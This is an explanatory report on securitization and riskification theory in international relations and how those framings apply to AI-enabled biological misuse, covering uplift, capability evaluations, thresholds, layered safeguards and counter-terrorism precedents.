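# Riskification and securitization as framings of AI-enabled biological misuse

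## What securitization and AI-enabled biological misuse are

Securitization is a concept from the field of international relations. It describes a process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and that acceptance allows measures the usual rules would forbid. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver introduced the idea and developed it most fully with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their group is known as the Copenhagen School.

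AI-enabled biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems to help obtain, make, modify or release a harmful biological agent. The definition excludes laboratory accidents and biological misuse that doesn't involve AI. Some people describe the danger as a threat to humanity, others as a gap in laboratory regulation. Securitization theory offers a way to ask how that choice of language affects what governments and companies do.

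### The Copenhagen School's model

Security studies long meant the study of military force. In the 1980s a growing number of scholars wanted the label to cover environmental damage, welfare and migration as well. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that if security includes every good that people want, the word no longer distinguishes anything. He asked instead what people do when they call something a security problem, and drew his answer from the philosophy of language. Some utterances are speech acts, meaning that saying the words performs the act, as in promising, betting or naming a ship. On Wæver's account, a state representative who says "security" performs such an act by claiming "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block some development.

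The 1998 book extended the idea well beyond military threats. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, lists five sectors in which an actor can raise a matter of life and death: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. In each sector, the actor makes the same kind of claim, that this issue must come before every other because the others will not matter if we fail to deal with it.

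Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrates the parts of securitization. The *securitizing actor*, who makes the claim, was Tony Blair's government. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says needs protection. Here it was Britain and its allies, but in other cases it might be a national culture or all of humanity. The *existential threat* was the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly possessed. The *audience* is the people whose agreement the actor needs. *Exceptional measures* are actions that break rules the actor would otherwise have to follow, in this case war. If the audience rejects the claim, the actor has made only a "securitizing move", according to *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction from E-International Relations.

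Iraq also shows how hard it is to judge whether an audience has accepted a securitizing argument. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) cites a study by Paul Roe that distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. Blair did not win the public's moral support, but Parliament gave him a formal mandate, and that was enough. Buzan and his co-authors had left the standard of acceptance loose. In a passage quoted in the same paper, they require only that the argument resonate enough to provide a platform from which an actor could justify emergency measures. An issue can therefore count as securitized before anyone has broken a rule, and an analyst has to judge whether the platform exists. Several critics regard this as the weakest part of the theory.

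An issue can be grave, and even military, without meeting the standard for securitization. In an interview published by Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan gave the example of Danish peacekeepers in Bosnia. He said that sending them was normal politics for Denmark, part of its foreign policy, and that Denmark's survival did not depend on it. He also mentioned Wæver's nickname for the alternative to normal politics, "panic politics".

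Wæver and Buzan (2020) insist that "normal politics" means whatever passed for normal in a given society before somebody declared an exception. Their paper, *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, is a reply to two scholars who had argued that the theory has racist foundations. Readers have often taken the phrase "normal politics" to mean calm, liberal, parliamentary debate, but a secretive dictatorship has rules too, and its rulers can securitize an issue by breaking them. Anyone who wants to call a measure exceptional must therefore first establish which rules were in force, and for a young technology there may be few.

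Some later writers define securitization without requiring that it break normal rules. Thierry Balzacq requires only a "customised policy" that an actor must undertake at once against an unprecedented threat, which could describe a good deal of bureaucratic work. The narrower definition, which requires an existential threat and exceptional measures, separates threats from risks better because some cases can fail to meet it.

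### Why its authors preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which issues shift "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process". Hansen (2012) quotes this 1998 definition in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* and notes that Buzan and his co-authors called desecuritization their preferred "long-range option".

The preference comes from the harm that successful securitization does to politics. According to Wæver and Buzan, appeals to necessity narrow the choices, a smaller elite makes the decisions, and people voice less dissent. Wæver pointed out in 1995 that power holders can exploit the security label to gain control of an issue, and that there is no neutral definition of security by which to prove them wrong.

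Wæver had Cold War Europe in mind. Communist governments in the East treated almost any contact with Western society as a danger to the state, which gave them a pretext to suppress it. Western politicians such as Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, tried to remove that pretext by stabilizing the existing order so that it could be overcome later. They thought a regime with less to fear would have fewer excuses for extraordinary powers. Wæver's slogan for the approach was "less security, more politics!" He credits it with softening those societies before 1989, but not with causing the regimes' collapse.

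He also doubted that it made sense to treat environmental damage as a security matter, although the label would help to mobilize people. One reservation, which he took from Buzan, was that the concept of security developed around contests of will, while environmental harm is mostly unintentional. Another was that calling something a security matter encourages the state to take charge of the defense. The first reservation doesn't apply to biological misuse, where somebody intends the harm, but the second may well apply.

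Wæver and Buzan hold that desecuritization is better in the abstract, but that a concrete situation may still call for emergency treatment if the attention and resources it brings outweigh the drawbacks.

It is less clear where an issue goes once it stops being treated as an emergency. Wæver and Buzan at first equated desecuritization with a return to political debate. Claudia Aradau objected in 2004 that an issue can instead pass to experts who manage it as a technical risk, with no more public argument than before, and they concede the point. Hansen found four different outcomes in the case studies she compared. An issue may lose its security label while the larger conflict still looms, as under détente, or a new threat may take its place. The parties may resolve the danger and open the issue to debate. Or the issue may drop out of politics, so that people who are still insecure go unheard.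 This is roughly what happened to female ex-combatants in Sierra Leone, who did not get the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received. Aradau's objection matters a good deal for AI and biology because so much of the work there is expert testing.

### AI tools and the stages of misuse

Discussions of biological misuse involve two kinds of AI tool. A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarize papers and guide a user through a problem. A biological design tool is narrower. It is trained on biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of proteins, and it predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes new molecules with properties that a researcher wants. People worry about language models mainly because they could give more people enough knowledge to attempt misuse, whereas the worry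 about design tools is more that they could increase what already skilled people are able to do. The two categories overlap in practice, since a language model can operate a design tool on a user's behalf.

Lalitha Sundaram, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, asks writers to say which kind of AI they mean, partly to discourage them from crediting AI with "near-magical qualities". Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say the danger depends on the combination of user and tool. A policy that stops a novice using a chatbot may do nothing to stop a trained biologist using a design program.

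An attempt at biological misuse broadly involves planning, acquiring an agent or what is needed to make one, producing it, and releasing it, and it can fail at any of these stages. AI does not affect them equally. Planning and design consist largely of information, which software handles well. Production takes place in a laboratory, where results have to hold up under repeated testing, and Sundaram calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point". Much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and seldom manage to write down, so a list of instructions is unlikely to be enough. Sundaram does not treat this barrier as permanent, because interactive coaching and the automation of laboratory work could both erode it.

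A March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reached a similar view, according to Sundaram. It found that AI tools available then or soon afterwards could help design biomolecules, including toxins, but could not modify or create a pathogen. The Academies knew of no datasets that could train a model to do so. The report also found that better design tools did not necessarily make it easier to produce a design in the laboratory. The CSET researchers likewise note that a design is a digital prediction and harms nobody until someone produces it. The findings about capability describe early 2025 and may be out of date, but the point about the laboratory depends less on how good the software is.

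The actor also matters. A state program and a lone amateur have very different starting points, and they differ in what Sundaram calls absorptive capacity, the ability to put outside knowledge to use. They also need a motive. Sundaram asks who would want to cause this kind of harm, even if every tool were available.

Biological weapons are already illegal. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the main treaty on the subject, prohibits them based on their purpose rather than the technology used to make them, so the ban applies whether or not AI was involved. People still disagree about who should be allowed to use the AI tools, after what tests and with what protections.

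### Uplift, evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task with AI over what they could do without it. The comparison is essential because, as the CSET researchers stress, even non-experts can find foundational information without AI. In an invented example, 20 of 100 beginners complete an exercise with a search engine and 30 of 100 complete it with a language model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. It would probably be larger if the comparison group had no internet, and it might vanish if the participants were experienced virologists. The choice of baseline may partly explain why assessments of language models disagree. By Sundaram's account, they have ranged from serious alarm to finding little advantage over an ordinary internet search.

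A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or help a person do. Testers may ask the model expert questions, have specialists probe it for dangerous help, or compare how well people perform with the model and with only ordinary resources, using a separate group for each. Nobody can responsibly test the whole path to a weapon, so testers use harmless stand-ins for parts of it and then have to argue what the results imply about the real thing.

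A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which a promise or rule requires the developer to have specified safeguards in place. The level is defined by the kind of help a model can give and the kind of person it can help. A *risk threshold* is a stated level of probability and harm above which somebody judges a risk unacceptable, so applying it requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. A developer can decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold without that estimate.

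*Layered safeguards* are several protections used together so that the failure of one need not lead to harm. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run a separate filter over its answers and check who its users are. The CSET researchers also want protections outside the model, including monitoring of certain physical materials and better training for researchers. They give the example of DNA synthesis screening, which a US executive order on AI required for federally funded research. If three protections each stop 80 percent of attempts and fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of attempts get past all of them. But if every attempt that gets past the first protection also gets past the second, the figure is 4 percent, five times as high. A determined expert may well make protections fail together.

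### Threat, risk or ordinary policy

Developers and governments can combine these parts into a system in which they evaluate a model for uplift, compare the results with a threshold and add safeguards if the model crosses it. Such a system could treat AI-enabled biological misuse as a threat, a risk or an ordinary policy matter. Treating it as a threat in the Copenhagen sense would require someone to claim that survival is at stake and win an audience's consent to breaking the rules. Treating it as a risk would follow a different pattern, which Olaf Corry named riskification in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), where people take lasting precautions against the conditions that make harm possible. If it is an ordinary policy matter, officials weigh the cost of screening DNA orders much as they weigh the cost of pesticide rules, and those who pay for the screening can negotiate.

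Talk of thresholds and safeguards does not settle whether a case counts as securitization. A company that withholds its own model after a worrying test normally breaks no rule, however dramatic its announcement. A government that seized the model without legal authority, arguing that humanity could not wait for a court, would be securitizing the issue in the sense Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described.

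## How riskification differs from securitization

By 2012 a number of writers on security had come to think that risk was the new security. They saw governments stretching securitization by making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were merely potential, hypothetical or less than existential. Corry took this change seriously but objected to describing it as securitization. The Copenhagen School's theory is precise because it reserves that term for one kind of claim, and it would become less precise if the term also covered every long-range plan for floods or epidemics. He concluded that presenting something as a risk is a different kind of claim, with its own rules, advantages and dangers, and called it riskification.

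### Direct causes and conditions

Securitization and riskification differ in the kind of cause they address. For Corry, a threat is a direct cause of harm, which will do damage unless someone stops it, while a risk is a constitutive cause, a condition that makes the harm possible. In a town fire, an arsonist is a direct cause, and the conditions include tightly packed timber houses and a fire brigade short of water. The town can still burn after the police arrest the arsonist, but rebuilding in brick would make later fires much less damaging, whether they start by arson or by accident.

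The two kinds of cause lead to different responses, since people can defend themselves against an arsonist but can only change a street plan. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry, who defines securitization as a plan to defend something valued against a threat and riskification as "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". A securitizing speaker points to what Corry calls "external and ungovernable threatening others", while a riskifying speaker points mostly to weaknesses in whatever needs protection and proposes "programmes for permanent changes" to make it less vulnerable. Corry calls this second-order security politics because it works on the conditions behind a danger.

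Whether something counts as a cause of harm or a condition for it depends on how it is described. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann 2013), a working paper, shows this, probably unintentionally. It says that a security approach deals with climate conflicts, while a risk approach tries to prevent the climate change that makes those conflicts possible. A few pages later, it describes a way of talking in which dangerous levels of carbon dioxide are themselves the threat, and the remedy might be a worldwide moratorium on greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide therefore belongs to the conditions in the first account and is a direct cause in the second. This doesn't refute Corry, but it means that his distinction sorts the claims people make about causes and can't be applied by looking at the physical facts alone.

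In biological misuse, the person who releases an agent is the direct cause, and a language model that helped with the planning is a condition. A speaker who describes the AI system as the attacker treats it as a direct cause. Corry developed his scheme for climate change, which has no enemy. Biological misuse always involves an actual or potential enemy, so people who discuss it can shift much more easily from describing conditions to naming culprits.

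### One danger in three grammars

Corry compares riskification with securitization and with ordinary politicization, which means putting a matter up for public decision. He compares their grammar, political imperative and performative effect. The grammar is the set of rules that each kind of claim follows. The political imperative is the action the claim calls for. The performative effect is what becomes legitimate once an audience accepts the claim.

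| | Securitization | Riskification | Ordinary politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An outside threat endangers the survival of something valued | Certain conditions make serious harm to it possible | The matter is one good among several |
| Political imperative | Defend it against the threat | Govern the conditions and make it more resilient | Balance it against the other goods |
| Performative effect | Exceptional measures become legitimate | Precautionary measures become legitimate | Trade-offs become legitimate |

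For normal governance, Morsut and Engen quote only the effect, "legitimation of trade-offs in relation to other goods". The first two entries in the last column are inferred from that effect.

In a hypothetical case, a new language model can coach a beginner through laboratory steps that used to need a trained supervisor, and some companies that sell synthetic DNA don't check who is ordering what. A minister could describe this situation in any of the three grammars, and much depends on which one they choose.

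A minister makes a securitizing move if she says that terrorists will use an AI model to release a plague that could end civilization, and that the government must stop them first, whatever the law says about property or privacy. If Parliament and the public accept this argument, she can seize the model, have officials read its users' conversations without warrants and detain people on suspicion. A small group would make these decisions quickly, and anyone who asked for a longer debate would seem to be helping the terrorists.

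Or she might say that nobody knows who would attempt this or when, but that a catastrophe is possible given the combination of a model that coaches beginners, DNA sellers who check nothing, and hospitals that would take weeks to notice an outbreak. Under her program, developers would test each new model before release and verify the identity of users who want advanced biology help. DNA sellers would screen their orders, and the health service would get better at spotting outbreaks. The program would have no natural end, since each new model changes the conditions.

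In the third version, she says that the model is useful to thousands of students and might someday be useful to a criminal. She says screening adds a day and a few dollars to each DNA order, and her department will require it where the benefit justifies the delay and expense. University laboratories lobby for an exemption and may well get one. She could also conclude that screening isn't worth the money, which would sound reckless in the other two grammars.

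DNA screening could appear in all three programs, as a decree that opens every customer's records to the intelligence services, a permanent duty that grows stricter as synthesis gets cheaper, or a modest rule with exemptions. The name of the measure is therefore weak evidence of which grammar is in use. A better clue is the kind of objection that would defeat it. Opponents of the decree have to deny that survival is at stake. Opponents of the permanent duty can argue that unscreened orders contribute little to the danger, or that screening will only send buyers abroad. Opponents of the modest rule need only show that it costs too much.

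Lists of typical tools are a poor guide for the same reason. Odeyemi (2021), in *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, adapts Corry's comparison into a longer table and puts monitoring and screening under securitization, next to profiling and detaining. That fits screening travelers at a border much better than screening DNA orders. He also puts the precautionary principle there, alongside the doctrine of preventive war. The principle holds that uncertainty about a grave harm does not justify delaying protection against it, and according to Morsut and Engen, Corry treats it as the guide to riskified policy. Both placements make some sense, because a government can take precautions against an enemy, as when it invades a country that might attack one day, or against a condition, as when it screens DNA orders. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, writing on counterterrorism, have argued that precaution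 can license drastic action too.

### Who riskifies, and who has to agree

Securitization theory includes an actor and an audience. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry doesn't identify the actors who riskify, so they have to assume that these are the people who talk about risk and hold positions that let them act on it.

Odeyemi fills part of the gap with what he calls climate-riskification. His riskifying actor is an epistemic community, a network of recognized experts who advise politicians on a difficult subject. He studied transcripts of meetings from 2001 to 2019 in the UN Security Council, the European Union and the UN's climate convention, and interviewed ten specialists. In his scheme, the experts make a riskifying move when they present climate change to one of these bodies as a security risk. The move begins to succeed when the body agrees, without serious opposition, that the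 subject deserves further discussion as a security matter. He sets a stricter test within the climate convention, where a committee's decision counts as a successful move only once the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body, has approved it.

The looser of these standards seems too easy to meet. An agreement to keep talking commits nobody to a program, and Corry's riskification is above all a program. *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (Odeyemi, 2021) concludes from the Security Council's debates that climate-riskification has occurred there. That may be right by the looser standard, but it could be right even if the Council had changed very little. The stricter standard is more useful because it requires approval from a body with authority over the response. Neither standard was designed for cases where the actor and the audience belong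 to the same company. This happens with AI when a company's researchers present a model as a biological risk and its executives approve the safeguards.

### Whether riskification is a kind of securitization

Corry keeps riskification outside securitization. Wæver's definition supports this, since a speaker who describes diffuse conditions and asks for better laboratory rules isn't claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann disagree. In their 2016 book *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, they treat risk as "a sub-category of security" and rename the Copenhagen School's original concept threatification, so that securitization has two forms, threatification and riskification. Kelle and Dando (2026) quote and adopt this proposal in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*.

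The proposal grew out of an argument about whether anyone had securitized climate change. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said that the attempts had failed because no emergency measures followed. Other scholars replied that climate change had reached the UN Security Council's agenda, which they considered a success. In their 2013 paper, von Lucke and colleagues tried to settle the argument by loosening two conditions. On their account, the threat no longer has to be immediate and existential, and "emergency measures" can include any measure that people would otherwise not accept as legitimate. Security and risk then become two ends of a continuum within a broader notion of securitization.

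The looser definition is more useful for comparison. Von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2016), in *Klimakämpfe*, observe that different securitizations of climate change have had opposing political consequences, which an analyst with a single yes-or-no category would miss. Its drawback is that a carbon tax that voters accept only because they are frightened would count as an emergency measure, and so might a good part of modern regulation.

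This disagreement is partly about terminology. Corry calls riskification a form of security politics and objects only to calling it securitization. Diez and his colleagues use "threatification" for roughly what Corry calls securitization.

But the translation fails in some cases, because Kelle and Dando draw the line between threat and risk slightly differently from Corry. They distinguish the two by degree, using riskification for dangers that are less immediate and that people regard as "more diffuse or weaker". Corry's distinction is one of kind, between causes of harm and conditions for it, and doesn't depend on how near or severe the harm is. Suppose an official warns that a model due for release next month, together with unchecked DNA sales, will put a catastrophe within reach of thousands of people. Corry would call this a risk, because the official describes the danger entirely as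 a set of conditions. Kelle and Dando would place it close to threatification, because the danger is near and enormous. If the official instead warns that a hostile state may build a biological arsenal in twenty years, the danger is distant and uncertain, which moves it toward riskification on Kelle and Dando's scale. Corry would still call it a threat, because an outside enemy is a threat however long it takes to arrive.

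Von Lucke and colleagues use both time and type of cause to distinguish security from risk. For climate change the two criteria usually agree, since greenhouse gases cause harm slowly. For AI, where forecasts often cover months or a few years, they can easily give different answers. Corry's criterion, type of cause, works better for AI because it doesn't require the analyst to draw a line between near and distant harms.

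The choice of definition also changes how many policies count as securitized. If two of ten hypothetical policies on AI and biology rested on a claim about an enemy, five on a claim about conditions and three on ordinary cost and benefit, Corry would count two as securitized, while Diez and his colleagues would count seven. A finding that "most AI policy is securitized" is therefore uninformative unless its author says which definition they used.

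Corry also differs from Diez and his colleagues on what counts as an improvement. For Corry, an issue that is reframed from a threat to a risk is no longer securitized, though it isn't part of ordinary politics either. For Diez and his colleagues, it has moved from one form of securitization to another, and it is desecuritized only when it fully returns to normal politics. Their vocabulary makes it harder to mistake a change of tone for a return to open debate. Von Lucke and colleagues worry that routine risk measures attract less public scrutiny than dramatic ones, and that over time the routine measures can amount to a milder but permanent state of emergency.

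Their paper can help a classifier avoid two other mistakes. The first is to classify a claim by the size of its referent object, the thing said to be in danger. They separate this object from the logic of the claim, and find both security and risk versions of claims about a territory, individual people and the whole planet. They expect risk language to be more common at the planetary level, where predictions are less certain. A statement that AI could endanger all of humanity may therefore still be riskifying. The second mistake is to assume that a claim is riskifying because the speaker uses the word "risk". If a speaker says that a catastrophe is so terrible that we must do whatever it takes to avoid it, and the precautions come to include illegal kidnapping or detention at Guantánamo, the claim has moved from risk to security.

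Some scholars think the two logics depend on each other. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) argues that everyday risk management relies on apocalyptic claims about humanity as a whole for its legitimacy, even though those claims rarely produce exceptional measures. Odeyemi says, conversely, that securitization requires riskification. Even if neither claim is right in general, a single document can open by warning of human extinction and then propose an annual audit, so an analyst who codes only the first page will misclassify it.

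### Risk without probability

In everyday usage, a risk is something that has some probability of happening, and engineers and insurers use the word in much the same way. Probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. If an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If experts can say only that the chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is between 1 and 1,000 deaths a year, a range that may be too wide to be much use.

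Riskification doesn't require this arithmetic. Morsut and Engen, of the University of Stavanger in Norway, compare it with risk governance, the field that studies how institutions assess, manage and communicate risks. They class riskification as constructivist, meaning that it treats a risk as the product of people interpreting a danger in a certain way. Risk governance is realist, meaning that it treats risks as existing whether or not anyone perceives them, and its researchers look for the best ways to measure them.

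A realist studying AI and biology would ask how many more beginners can finish a laboratory task with a model's help. A constructivist would ask how biology came to be one of the dangers that developers test for, who decided this and who had no say. A constructivist can accept that the danger is real, but somebody still has to choose whether to call it a threat, a risk or a nuisance, and that choice has consequences.

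Older definitions of risk put probability at the center, but even realists no longer do. Morsut and Engen cite the risk scientist Terje Aven, who defines risk as an uncertain consequence for something people value. Aven and a co-author now call probability "just one tool for describing uncertainty". Risk governance also accepts that some risks cannot be calculated. Morsut and Engen describe a scheme by Ortwin Renn that separates simple risks, whose causes and effects are clear, from complex, uncertain and ambiguous ones. A risk is uncertain when the knowledge needed to calculate it is missing or poor, and ambiguous when people disagree about what the evidence means or which values should prevail.

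AI-enabled biological misuse seems to be both uncertain and ambiguous in Renn's scheme. Assessments of how much models help have varied widely, and people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about whether open research is worth some added danger. Officials can handle a simple risk by finding the cheapest effective measure. For an ambiguous risk, the recommendation in risk governance is to involve everyone with a stake, through means such as parliamentary proceedings and consultations, because more expert testing doesn't resolve a disagreement about values.

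Morsut and Engen say that the two approaches overlap when uncertainty and ambiguity are high, and they list the precautionary principle under both. At one point they also describe riskification as thinking in terms of probabilities, among other things, which makes their contrast slightly less clear. Von Lucke and colleagues link riskification more closely to probabilities, since several of their risk discourses rely on statistical assessments to find the groups or regions in danger. The sensible reading is that riskified policies can use probabilities but don't need them. For example, a rule could require every developer to test new models for dangerous biological help, restrict the ones that give it and strengthen the safeguards each year. This rule would be thoroughly riskified even without probabilities, because it describes a condition and sets up a lasting program to govern it.

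People can use probabilities without riskifying anything in Corry's sense. An insurer does this when pricing flood cover. A president who cites a 5 percent chance of human extinction as grounds for suspending the courts is using a probability to securitize.

### Five questions for a real policy

The first three questions below come from Corry's comparison. This report adds the fourth and fifth, which concern how well a policy handles evidence, a matter his three grammars do not settle.

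1. How does the policy describe the cause of harm? Most documents on biological misuse will mention both attackers and conditions, so it helps to check which of them the measures act on. A preamble about terrorists followed by forty pages on model testing describes a threat and governs a risk.

2. Is the aim to defend or to govern? Defense aims to defeat or remove the threat, and could in principle finish. Governing brings a danger down to a tolerable level and keeps it there. Von Lucke and colleagues add the awkward question "tolerable for whom?", since the people who set the level may not be the ones who would suffer most. In the climate case, rich countries dominate the debate and poor populations take the worst of the damage.

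3. Are the measures exceptional or lasting? Exceptional measures break a rule, so the answer should name the rule. Alarm alone is no evidence. *Emergency measures*, a comparison of terrorism and climate change as security issues in several countries, found that governments justified and enacted exceptional measures against terrorism and none against climate change, and attributed the gap mainly to the governments' ideological commitments. The two answers can also overlap, as when an emergency power never expires. Morsut and Engen offer COVID-19 lockdowns as an illustration of riskification, on the grounds that authorities explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate. It is a doubtful example. Lockdowns suspended ordinary freedoms for a limited time, and an audience's consent is part of successful securitization as well.

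4. Does the policy estimate likelihood and harm? (Addition.) The two deserve separate answers, because a policy may describe the harm in detail, as mass casualties for instance, and give no idea how likely it is. A missing estimate doesn't make a policy any less riskified. It does mean that nobody can use the policy to say whether the danger is larger than the one posed by natural epidemics, or how much of it a given safeguard removes.

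5. Can evidence relax the measures as well as tighten them? (Addition.) Precaution tends to work in one direction. A developer who cannot rule out that a model helps beginners adds a safeguard, and if a later trial finds no such help, the safeguard may stay because nobody has the job of removing it. A policy passes this test if it says what result would justify loosening a measure and who would decide. The standard of proof needn't be the same both ways. A company can restore a filter that it dropped too early, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before a release of that kind.

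## Whether treating a danger as a risk prevents emergency measures

Corry holds that riskification doesn't lead to exceptional measures against threatening outsiders. If that is part of the definition, no case could count against it, because a minister who talks about risk and then suspends the courts has stopped riskifying. The claim is more interesting as a prediction that governments will break fewer rules over a danger they describe as a set of conditions than over one they describe as an enemy. Counter-terrorism after September 11, 2001 is a hard test of that prediction, because governments talked constantly about managing risk and also detained people without trial.

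### Precautionary risk in the war on terror

Aradau and van Munster (2007), in *Governing terrorism through risk*, try to explain why policies as different as the invasion of Iraq and identity cards appeared together after the September 11 attacks. Other scholars had attributed this mix to the ignorance or interests of the people in charge. Aradau and van Munster argue that a single way of thinking about risk connected the policies. Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, they treat risk as a method of governing, in which officials imagine possible futures and intervene in the present to control them.

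The method has changed over time. At first, prudent individuals were supposed to look after themselves. Social insurance, which grew up in nineteenth-century France, then treated workplace accidents as a normal part of working life and compensated injured workers instead of disputing who was to blame. Neoliberal governments later pushed much of the responsibility back onto individuals, who had to buy their own protection. Insurance works when someone can estimate how often a harm occurs and money can make up for the loss. Aradau and van Munster use "precautionary risk" for the method governments add when they believe neither condition holds.

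The process begins when officials describe terrorism as "doubly infinite", meaning that the damage would be irreparable and the chance of an attack incalculable. Aradau and van Munster argue that terrorism doesn't have these properties by nature, and the insurance industry's experience supports their claim. After the 2001 attacks, an official of the US General Accounting Office told Congress that insurers considered terrorism uninsurable. Congress created a temporary government backstop in 2002, but private companies remained major insurers against terrorism. They passed some of the risk to capital markets, where investors will speculate on an event even if nobody can estimate its frequency.

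If officials accept the description, they also change their standard for what is tolerable. An insurer can tolerate a loss that somebody will pay for, but no payment could make up for an irreparable catastrophe. Any remaining risk therefore seems unacceptable, and officials plan for the worst case instead of the likely one. Aradau and van Munster call this standard "zero risk".

Refusing to accept any risk leads to wider surveillance. Police who use profiling normally sort people into groups and watch the suspicious ones. But the British Home Office reported that nothing had marked out the four men who bombed London on July 7, 2005, and called them "unexceptional". If an attacker could be anyone, officials who accept no risk have to watch everyone. Aradau and van Munster cite stop-and-search policies, biometric identifiers and identity cards, and note that profiling of minorities continued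 alongside them. Watching everyone also produces many false alarms. Suppose 600 people in a country of 60 million are plotting attacks, and a screening system catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag about 600,000 innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter.

Even with this much information, a government can't be sure who will attack, so at some point its leaders have to decide without knowing. Tony Blair defended the Iraq war in these terms in March 2004. He conceded that intelligence is not hard fact and asked his critics, "would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" A leader who argues this way no longer claims that the evidence compels the decision. He is choosing which mistake he would rather make, which is easy if one of them would be an irreversible catastrophe.

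The burden of proof then shifts to the suspect. Britain held foreign terrorism suspects in Belmarsh prison without trial, and Aradau and van Munster say it hardly mattered if the evidence against them was as slight as a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. Officials made the decision, and the prisoners had to show that they were harmless. In 2005, Parliament replaced this system with control orders, which let the home secretary restrict a suspect's daily life. In September 2007, officials used one to stop a man from studying biology at college, because the course might have taught him to handle substances that could be used in an attack. They were targeting something that could make harm possible, much as Corry's riskification does, but with a power that most people would call exceptional.

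Aradau and van Munster conclude that emergency decisions and bureaucratic routine coexist. They explain persuasively how the policies fit together, but they don't establish that risk language caused them, since they don't compare Britain with a country that suffered similar attacks and talked about them differently. The Belmarsh detentions also had a more traditional justification. To hold the suspects, Britain had to suspend part of its obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits this only in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". That is very close to the Copenhagen School's definition of a securitizing claim. The claim of an existential threat probably made detention without trial possible, and precautionary thinking probably made thin evidence seem sufficient to detain someone.

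Precaution also has milder versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the usual source for the precautionary principle, applies it only to "cost-effective measures". A government that has to show a measure is cost-effective must still weigh it against other goals. The zero-risk standard drops that requirement, which leads to most of the alarming consequences that Aradau and van Munster describe.

### Clapton's objection

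William Clapton, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2020 that governments have used the language of risk to justify exceptional measures. He draws two of his cases from Donald Trump's first term as US president. If he is right, a lack of exceptional measures can't distinguish risk from threat.

In January 2017, Trump suspended entry to the United States for citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. The order excluded travelers because of their nationality, without accusing any individual of planning anything, on the grounds that officials might fail to spot an attacker among them. This closely resembles precautionary risk, in which the future harm is uncertain and a whole population is suspect. The ban was drastic, but it is less clear whether it was exceptional in the narrow sense of breaking a rule. Courts blocked the early versions, but in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a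 third, holding that Congress had given the president the necessary power.

The border wall is a better example of a president escaping a rule. Congress gave Trump only about a quarter of the $5.7 billion he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. In February 2019 he declared a national emergency, which allowed him to divert military construction money to the project. A statute lets presidents declare emergencies, so his lawyers could argue that this was legal too, but he had plainly got around a decision that the legislature normally makes. The example is difficult for Clapton, though, because the declaration relied on a claim about a threat. It described the situation at the border as a crisis that threatened core national security interests. Language about risk may still have helped to justify the wall.

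Clapton takes a third example, the intervention in Afghanistan, from Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones, who study how states manage dangers that cross borders. The war began in 2001 as an attack on two enemies, al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and became a twenty-year effort to build an Afghan state that would no longer shelter terrorists. The second part fits Corry's description of riskification fairly well, because it was a long program to change the conditions that made attacks possible, but it also involved foreign armies. A program can therefore look like patient risk management to the government that runs it and like a suspension of normal politics to the people who live under it. Corry doesn't specify whose normal politics should count when he compares the grammars.

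Clapton proposes distinguishing threats from risks by certainty and time instead. A threat is a relatively definite danger that is present or close, while a risk is a danger that may or may not arise in the future. The response is no longer part of the definition, so a government may meet a threat with routine policing or a risk with an invasion. These definitions are better for studying whether risk language restrains governments, because the answer then depends on evidence rather than on how the terms are defined.

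But the proposal drops the distinction between a cause of harm and a condition for it. Under it, as on Kelle and Dando's scale, an enemy who might attack in a few years is a risk, while Corry would still call him a threat. Many of the harshest measures after 2001 targeted people who might carry out attacks, so Clapton can count them as risk management and Corry as defense against threats. Much of their disagreement comes from classifying the same cases differently.

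### The costs of permanent precaution

A government can treat people badly in the name of reducing risk without breaking any rules, and several objections to riskification concern this possibility.

Precaution against a risk never ends. *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, by the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, defines risk as the anticipation of a catastrophe, not the catastrophe itself, so a year without an attack doesn't show that the risk has gone. Aradau and van Munster observe that techniques for controlling the future always fail eventually, and that each failure creates demand for new techniques and more knowledge. Officials can therefore cite the absence of attacks as proof that surveillance works, and the next attack as proof that they need more of it.

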